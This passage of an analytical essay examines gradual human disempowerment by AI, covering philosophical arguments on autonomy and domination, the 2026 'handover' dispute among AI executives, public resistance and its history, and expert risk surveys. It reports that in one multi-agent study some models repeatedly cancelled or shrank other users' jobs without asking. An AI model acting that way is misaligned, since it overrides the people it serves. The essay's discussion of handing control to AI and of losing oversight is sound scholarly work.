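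### Can anything make up for lost autonomy?

Krook's first and third premises conflict. If no reward can make up for losing autonomy, it is irrational to give autonomy up for a better life, however good the AI is. Krook could reply that nobody loses their autonomy in a single decision. Letting AI plan dinner gives up very little autonomy, and so does handing over the next small choice, but after ten thousand such choices a person may no longer be running their own life. This version of the argument is more plausible. It also suggests a modest remedy, since people could keep the decisions that matter most to them and leave small ones, such as what to have for dinner, to AI.

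The claim that no reward could be enough is much harder to defend, because autonomy can be extremely valuable without outweighing everything else. Someone who joins the army or a monastery gives up control over where they live and when they get up, and may never regret it. If a mother could save her child's life only by letting an AI system run her affairs from then on, most parents in her position would accept, and few people would call them irrational.

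Krook defends his claim by comparing people under benevolent AI to "happy slaves". In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Krook answers that nobody in captivity can be truly happy. He cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

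Douglass's testimony is strong evidence that the slaveholders were wrong about the facts. But he was describing people whose owners could whip them and sell their children, so we can learn little from his testimony about whether people could be happy under AI systems that treated them well. Krook also needs an example of someone who is unfree and really happy to show that happiness cannot make up for lost freedom, but he denies that such a person could exist. Most people would think it wrong to own a slave even if the slave were happy, but Krook doesn't fully explain why.

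### The case for deferring

People have always let others make some decisions for them. Airline passengers don't choose the plane's altitude, and patients under anaesthetic don't direct the surgeon. They don't seem less free as a result, because they chose to rely on an expert to get something they wanted.

One of Krook's own sources, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, supports this. Krook borrows his idea that autonomous people act on the desires they want to have. A woman saving for a house might tell her AI assistant to block late-night purchases. When it blocks one, she is annoyed for a minute and then glad. On Frankfurt's view, she may be more autonomous with the assistant than without it.

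The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that, roughly, people should accept an authority when it is a better guide than their own judgement to what they already have good reason to do. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. By this test, people should let a reliable AI system set drug doses, but could reasonably refuse to let it choose their spouse, even if it would choose better. The test lets people delegate more decisions as AI improves, but never all of them.

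Refusing help from AI also harms people. Suppose AI triage would save one more life for every 1,000 emergency patients. A hospital with 20,000 such patients a year that refused it for the sake of human autonomy would let 20 people die each year whom it could have saved. The refusal would protect the doctors' freedom to decide, but it would give patients no more autonomy, because they never chose the order of treatment.

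This is a strong case for letting AI do a great deal, but it depends on protections against the expert as well as on the expert's skill. A passenger who distrusts an airline can fly with another one. A regulator can withdraw a pilot's licence, and the pilot's authority over the passengers ends soon after landing. In the comfortable version of the scenario, people have no such protections against the AI systems that run their society.

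### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why such protections matter. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit therefore rejects the view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Krook quotes a definition similar to Pettit's in passing, but bases his argument on lost autonomy.

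Non-domination better explains what is wrong with owning a happy slave, because it doesn't require the slave to be secretly miserable or freedom to be worth more than anything else. It also explains why people can't regain their freedom just by getting used to its loss. If freedom only meant being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could become free by no longer wanting to leave.

Pettit's account allows for delegation. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for it that evening, she refuses. She is interfering with him but not dominating him, because he set the terms and can have the key back tomorrow. A society could also let AI make many decisions, and even overrule people, without losing its freedom, provided it could take the power back. To do that, the hospital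 in the opening example would need several years' notice and staff who don't exist, so its board no longer really has that power.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever mistreating people, it would be strange to call those people as unfree as the subjects of a tyrant. Pettit can reply that a person who depends on someone else's goodwill has a lower status, however reliable the goodwill is. Readers who care mainly about what happens to people may find this reply unconvincing.

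It may also be unclear who is doing the dominating. Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, so a flood can ruin someone's plans without dominating them. If thousands of separate AI systems run society without any common purpose, they may be more like the flood. But in the hospital, the supplier could retune the triage agent whenever it liked. As long as companies can do that, patients are subject to the companies' unchecked power, however well the software treats them.

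### Life without necessary work

People who kept the power to take back control from AI could still have nothing important to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that humanity has developed AI safely and governs itself reasonably well, then asks what people would have left to live for.

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem. Retired people already fill their days with exercise, cooking, study and grandchildren. But Bostrom argues that sufficiently advanced technology could make these efforts unnecessary too. A drug might keep people fit without exercise, a device might give them knowledge without study, and a robot might look after a child better than they could. People would then have few practical reasons to do anything themselves.

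Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they use a club to get the ball to the hole instead of carrying it there. Other purposes come from ties to people and traditions. If a man promises his friend that he will sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice can't keep the promise for him. Bostrom concludes that life in such a world could be extremely good, though people would have fewer of the purposes that come from being needed.

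Artificial goals may be more fragile than this suggests. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never done a run before, but after a couple of days of prompting he had a world record. That could discourage someone who had spent years on the old record. But chess is still hugely popular nearly thirty years after a computer beat the world champion. Players banned computers from ordinary tournaments, so the contest between people stayed interesting.

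A lack of purpose and a lack of control are separate problems. A pensioner who spends her days gardening may do nothing that society needs, but she can still help vote out a government. *Deep Utopia* is good evidence that comfort without work need not be empty, but it is much less useful for judging comfort without control, because Bostrom largely assumes that the political problems have been solved.

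### Is it an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a desirable future. Relative disempowerment, which leaves people well off, doesn't obviously fit. The answer depends on what makes a future desirable and whether people could ever recover their influence.

| What matters most | If people could take control back | If they never could |
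|---|---|---|
| How well people's lives go | Good | Good while AI stays benevolent |
| Autonomy, whatever the reward (Krook) | A loss that comfort can't make up for | A catastrophe |
| Not living under unchecked power (Pettit) | Acceptable | Unfreedom, however comfortable |
| Humanity's long-term potential (Bostrom) | Not an existential catastrophe | Depends on which futures it rules out |

Someone who cares only about how well lives go still has a reason to worry if the dependence is permanent. Suppose the AI systems have a 1% chance in each century of ceasing to be benevolent. They would have about a 90% chance of staying benevolent for a thousand years, but only about a 37% chance of doing so for ten thousand. People might recover from such a change if they could take back control, but if they couldn't, it could end everything they valued.

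This argument is limited because people in charge can also do terrible things. If human government carried a 2% chance per century of something equally bad, such as a nuclear war that ended civilisation, people would be safer leaving the AI systems in charge. The power to take back control is therefore good insurance only if people would use it reasonably well.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Such a dystopia could be a world that its inhabitants don't want but can't coordinate to leave, or one they want only because they are mistaken about what is good. A comfortable dependence might be either, so it matters what people think of it before they enter it.

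Most Americans don't seem to want a comfortable dependence on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, describes a Blue Rose Research survey that asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures AI companies hope for. Of those surveyed, 65% opposed a world without work, while 20% welcomed it. In the same survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

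These answers are good evidence that AI companies don't have people's consent to build such a world. They are weaker evidence that people would dislike living in it, because nobody has lived in it yet. People might well come to like it, just as users often approve of conversations in which they defer to AI. But their approval wouldn't settle whether the dependence was a catastrophe if AI systems had spent decades influencing what they wanted.

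On balance, relative disempowerment alone shouldn't be called an existential catastrophe. A society that had handed most decisions to AI, but could take them back within a few years, would have kept its potential. The label becomes reasonable if people could never take control back, even through a long and difficult recovery. Even then, someone who cares only about welfare could reasonably disagree.

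### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry have started to argue about this in public, under the name "handover". In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged them to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

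Some people think such dependence would be good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that it's hard to see how people could establish this, what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

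On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will safely cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they should. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. She wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others think refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. She quoted Amodei as saying in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones where "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also noted that he had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

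Rival executives had already spoken out against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had called giving AI control a "terrible idea" and said it could happen by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He also said that if curing cancer meant people would "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

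Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he thinks AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that he drew a comparison with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI a "terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought was clearly desirable in many cases. He accepted that some automation might need to slow or stop, for example where AI helps build its successors without enough human supervision.

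Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's denial matches his previous public statements. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The executives all sell competing products, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so they had commercial reasons to present themselves as defenders of human control.

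The view that Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees resembles Raz's test without its exception, because it gives authority to whoever gets the best results. Ball's silent consensus is mainly a prediction, and a person can believe it while regretting it. Alexander would give people one last decision, but Pettit would ask whether they could ever reverse it. Wang's sentence is too short to show which position it supports, since both Krook and Pettit could agree with it. Altman's refusal to trade all agency for a cancer cure is close to Krook's claim that no reward is enough, though a "sales pitch" may fail for reasons unrelated to morality. Amodei's position is closest to Pettit's on government and to Raz's on individual tasks.

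Altman and Amodei therefore disagree less than it appears from the headlines. Neither has explained how people would stay in control of AI systems much more capable than humans. Mowshowitz thinks nobody has a workable plan for this, other than not building superintelligent AI.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible but hard to apply. The hospital's triage agent completes a task, but by deciding which patients go first, it also decides how the town rations emergency care, which is a political question. If AI systems did enough tasks like this in welfare offices, courts and armies, they could end up governing without any parliament having voted for it. Pettit's account suggests that we can tell when this has happened by asking whether elected people could still take those tasks back.

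## Whether people would notice and change course in time

Elected governments will take tasks back from AI only if enough people notice what they are losing and demand a change while it is still feasible. Most accounts of gradual disempowerment expect this public response to be too weak or too late. Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these accounts have barely considered how the public might respond. His August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, focuses on the argument by Kulveit and colleagues and on Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms.

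### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. For example, a hospital that loses radiologists relies more on AI and so loses more radiologists. The scenarios leave out negative feedback, meaning reactions that could counteract the change, such as people going on strike or voting the health minister out.

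Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss voting, regulation and consumer choice, and argue that each will weaken. But he is right that they say little about organised conflict. He notes that they mostly assume security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution.

He also criticizes them for expecting AI to spread at much the same pace everywhere. He blames both faults on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

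Jedlička then describes several ways people might redirect AI, including by how they interpret it. If enough customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, he argues, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Public interpretation could also protect AI from blame it deserves. When the hospital's triage agent sends frail old people home too early, their families may blame the nurses or the health minister.

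People who share an interpretation may organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing a movement of people who have lost work or independence to it. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But the loyalists would have more money, and their number would grow as more firms came to rely on AI.

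Differences between political systems could also slow AI or send it in different directions. The European Union regulates markets more heavily than the United States and protects workers better, while China's Communist Party can restrict a technology without winning a vote. Uneven adoption would matter a great deal for the third link of the scenario, because a country that adopted medical AI slowly would still have radiologists who could train other countries' doctors, just as the hospital in the opening example might borrow staff from the next town.

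People often push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. A driver whose car won't take him to a party may start to hate the software, however good the reasons. But people also become attached to AI. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who had grown up with such robots might well protest against restricting them, as GPT-4o's users did when OpenAI withdrew it.

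### Upheaval before the technology arrives

Jedlička's most original claim is that expecting transformative AI could itself cause an upheaval. The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička coins "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. For example, voters who expected to lose their jobs to AI within five years might elect a government that closed data centres, so the prediction of mass unemployment would help to prevent it.

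He concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the past societies that corrected their course are the ones still here to study.

The idea is hard to test, because Jedlička doesn't say how large a break must be to count, and a break could lead to anything from a ban on AI to deeper dependence. But it draws attention to a questionable assumption in the gradual scenario, that people won't react until they have already lost their influence.

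Upheavals are hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly what people think. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, showed why in 1978. Suppose 100 doctors are deciding whether to refuse to work with a triage agent. The first will refuse whatever anyone else does. The second will refuse once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first refusal triggers the second, which triggers the third, and soon all 100 are refusing.

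Now suppose the hospital offers the second doctor a promotion, and she decides to wait until two colleagues have refused. The first doctor still refuses, but everyone else is now waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows. A survey of the doctors' opinions would look almost the same in both cases. The example supports Jedlička, because it shows that a society that looks passive may be close to revolt. It also shows that an employer can sometimes stop a revolt by offering one person a promotion.

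### How resistance could fail

Kulveit and colleagues could reply to Jedlička that people will resist but lose. One reason is that a country that refuses AI falls further behind as its rivals advance. Suppose two countries have equally large economies and one of them refuses AI. If the other's economy grows 5% more each year, it will be 5% larger after one year, 63% larger after ten, and more than two and a half times as large after twenty. Voters might accept the first gap, but the last would frighten a defence minister. A one-year pause is therefore a much smaller demand than asking a country to do without AI for good.

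Governments could also suppress resistance, using AI systems that would not sympathise with protesters the way police officers might. Or they could buy it off with payments or free services for the groups most likely to cause trouble.

In Imperial Germany, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's government tried to suppress the labour movement by outlawing socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890. In the 1880s it also introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, partly to win workers over. Neither policy worked as Bismarck had hoped. By 1912 the Social Democrats were the largest party in parliament, and workers still had the insurance.

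This is good evidence that suppression and payments don't reliably end a mass movement. But the German government needed the people who voted for the Social Democrats to work in factories and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens once a government can do without such people.

### Luddites and Swing rioters

From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, known as Luddites, broke machines that they blamed for low pay and shoddy goods. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813. Textile machinery kept spreading. The state was able to suppress the movement with obedient soldiers and without advanced technology.

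In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and transported about 500 to Australia. Jedlička treats both revolts as evidence that new technology provokes organised resistance, but admits that their direct effects were often short-lived.

The Swing rioters achieved more than this suggests. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička relies on, concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the riots were the most effective machine-breaking of the century. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament widened the right to vote the next year, though most farm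 labourers did not gain it until 1884.

Jedlička is right that societies rarely accept disruptive machines quietly, but resistance can fail to stop them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. The Swing rioters delayed one machine in one region but did not prevent farming from mechanising. By the time farming mechanised, many labourers' children had moved to the towns.

### Technologies that people restricted

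Some other technologies met lasting resistance. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. The bans were easy to accept because hardly anyone wanted cloned babies and Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. But a rule like this can't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, against a broad scientific consensus, and a court later sent him to prison.

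Several countries have given up nuclear power. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch on a plant they had already built. Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany is the most instructive case because it already depended on nuclear power, which produced about 30% of its electricity in 2000. That year, the government agreed with power companies to phase out the plants. A later government extended the plants' lives, then reversed that decision months later, after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

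The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear power by burning coal, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Germany's exit is therefore good evidence that a democracy can withdraw from an important technology even when doing so is very harmful. But Germany could turn to coal, wind and its neighbours' power stations, and its people didn't have to relearn anything to use the electricity. A country that withdrew from medical AI would need thousands of trained doctors to replace it.

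European Union governments blocked approvals of new genetically modified crops from about 1998 to 2004. EU farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya for animal feed. It can still farm without modified seed, but its meat industry relies on farmers elsewhere who use it. A country that kept AI out of its own offices could similarly end up buying software, drug designs and financial services from countries that use it.

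| | Cloning babies | Nuclear power | Modified crops in Europe | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people lose without it** | Almost nothing | Power they can get in other ways | Somewhat cheaper farming | Help they use every day, and perhaps lives |
| **How easily officials can find it** | With difficulty, but few people can do it | Very easily | Easily, by testing plants | Easily in large data centres, with difficulty in ordinary use |
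| **What rivals gain by keeping it** | Almost nothing | Cheaper power in some places | Cheaper crops | Possibly a large economic and military advantage |

Only one feature of AI clearly makes it easier to restrict. Companies train the most powerful models in enormous data centres, so governments could find and control that training much as they do nuclear reactors. Stopping a clinic from using an existing model would be far harder, especially if the clinic could run it on its own computers.

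The benefits of AI also go directly to the people who would have to vote against it. Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms every week would soon notice a ban. European shoppers, by contrast, lost nothing obvious when they rejected genetically modified maize, because its benefits went mostly to farmers and seed companies.

Countries sometimes give up a technology even when a rival might keep it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, during the Cold War, partly because it had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built a huge programme. This suggests that a country will give up a technology unilaterally when it would be safe even if a rival cheated. It's doubtful that any major power believes this about AI.

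Disasters also helped the opponents of nuclear power by giving people the same reason to act at the same time. An AI accident could do this too, but there is no such accident in the comfortable version of the scenario. People would have to organise against a slow loss of influence while their lives were getting better.

### What Americans think

Many Americans already have concerns about the pace of AI development, but noticing a problem is not enough to change course. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

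The poll also casts some doubt on the argument from rivalry. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. But slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for government AI policy to focus on competing with China, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control. Fear of falling behind may therefore make governments more reluctant than voters to slow AI down.

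It is less clear which party these voters could support. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. People who dislike the pace of AI may also still use it. In the same poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

A poll like this measures opinion, and public worry alone doesn't change how a hospital or army uses AI. Resistance counts as corrective feedback only when it changes how AI is used, and so far it has done that mostly in particular places and trades.

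### Where resistance has changed something

Data centres are the easiest target for public opposition because they are large and have neighbours. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project that would have needed a lot of water and power. The developer redesigned it to use less water and pursued it outside the city. Residents usually object to noise, water use and electricity bills, not to losing control of society. Their opposition can still slow AI down, but a company that addresses these concerns may face little further resistance.

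Union contracts have had a more direct effect on how employers use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from counting AI's output as a writer's work or making writers use AI. American dockworkers won a contract in early 2025 that keeps fully automated equipment out of East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed them. When their contracts expire, they will have to bargain again with employers who may need them less.

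Some laws require people to keep making certain decisions. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The California rule protects patients only if the professional reads the file, and a doctor with forty cases on the screen could comply by clicking to approve each refusal.

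The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on paper. It bans some uses, such as systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and requires human oversight of AI in high-risk areas such as hiring. The bans took effect in February 2025, but in November 2025, before the oversight rules had come into force, the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly to reduce the burden on companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure, though a delay would also give regulators time to write rules that work.

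Even leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Such a call is only an opinion. A slowdown would mainly reduce the danger of AI that people can't control, and would do much less about dependence. In the hospital example, the triage agent only has to be cheaper than a good doctor, not smarter, for the hospital to lose its fallback.

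### Would a loyal AI help people organise?

AI might also make resistance easier. Carl Shulman argued in 2019 that people with reasonably obedient AI would use it to undo the damage from a slow loss of control. Suppose every patient had an AI adviser that worked only for them. It could discover that the hospital had tuned its triage agent to save money, find 10,000 other patients with the same complaint, and draft a lawsuit. Few people have the time or knowledge to do this now.

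But loyal advice can't solve every problem of cooperation. In the earlier example of two firms that read medical scans, an adviser loyal to either firm would still tell it to drop human review. The two advisers could work out an agreement to keep review, but a court or regulator would still have to enforce it.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of AI agents, in which each user had their own agent, with a single agent that served everyone. They ran five leading models through 77 scenarios that involved sharing a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. The teams did worse on average in all four settings, even when their agents could message one another.

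In the budget scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more computing than was available, so not every job could run as requested. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. Larger teams were often less active. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. This resembles a problem in politics, where each member of a large group waits for someone else to act. Some of the other models had the opposite fault and repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

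The clinic scenarios are closer to the hospital example. The calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine patient to get its urgent patient seen in time, and the routine patient then needed a new appointment. When the facts about each urgent patient came in over several calls, teams using GPT-5.6-sol completed both tasks in 57% of cases, while the coordinator did so in 93%. When the facts came in a single call, teams succeeded in 93% of cases and the coordinator in 97%. Missing information was only part of the problem, because Opus 5 agents often had all the information they needed and still failed to book the patient.

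Messages didn't always help either. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of cases where a team completed the order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request or belonged to the user who made it. But the agent often finalised the order or booking before reading the message.

Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this. Success for Opus 5 teams rose from about 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when the researchers told clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call. Adding a leader helped with the shared budget. In the group orders, 73% of the Opus 5 cases that had failed succeeded under a rule that stopped agents from checking out until they had read their messages, compared with 46% when the researchers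 reran them without the rule.

These were tests of bookings and budgets, so they are weak evidence about political organising. The researchers designed the scenarios so that users' wishes would clash, whereas patients suing the same hospital mostly want the same thing. Newer models may also cooperate better. Still, most of the fixes came from someone who could set rules for all the agents or put one of them in charge. People with loyal AI advisers would probably still need unions, courts and regulators to do this. It would be easier to let one AI system coordinate everyone, but that would give it a great deal of authority.

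### How 272 experts rated the risk

History offers no close precedent, so researchers have also asked experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

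The survey covered 24 risks. Experts took each risk they said they knew about and divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures, and once assuming that practical, cost-effective measures would be taken. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

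One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate key decisions to AI or AI makes decisions that reduce their control. This is close to gradual disempowerment, and 127 of the experts claimed expertise in it. They did not place it among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They estimated a 5% to 10% chance that loss of agency would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical measures in place.

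Some experts described something very close to this scenario. One expected society to depend so critically on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong. Another cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for estimating the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new measures and 5% with them. They disagreed about who should prevent it. One held users mainly responsible for delegating badly, while another blamed the developers who design the systems.

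A related risk, relying on AI too much or using it unsafely, ranked 20th of 24 risks for severity. But it came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what concerned people, or that experts gave more weight to familiar risks outside their own field.

The scale fits gradual disempowerment particularly badly. It has columns for deaths, financial losses, rights and democratic norms, but none for losing influence while staying comfortable. An expert who thought people would happily hand every important decision to AI might not know how to rate that outcome. An AI-related recession that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if everyone recovered within two years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, notes that experts had to use the highest level whenever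 several kinds of harm were possible. The ratings also stop at 2030, long before most versions of the scenario would be complete, and don't measure whether the harm would be permanent.

Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Seeing other experts' answers can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also draw people towards a shared mistake. The ratings therefore don't reliably measure how likely loss of agency is, but they are good evidence that many specialists take it seriously and see other dangers as more urgent in the next few years.

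The experts expected practical measures to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but they were not asked which measures would work. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, reports that they considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for acting. It concludes that voluntary action by companies won't be enough without rules and people to enforce them. In the hospital example, the families who complained had the most reason to want a change, but only the supplier could adjust the triage agent.
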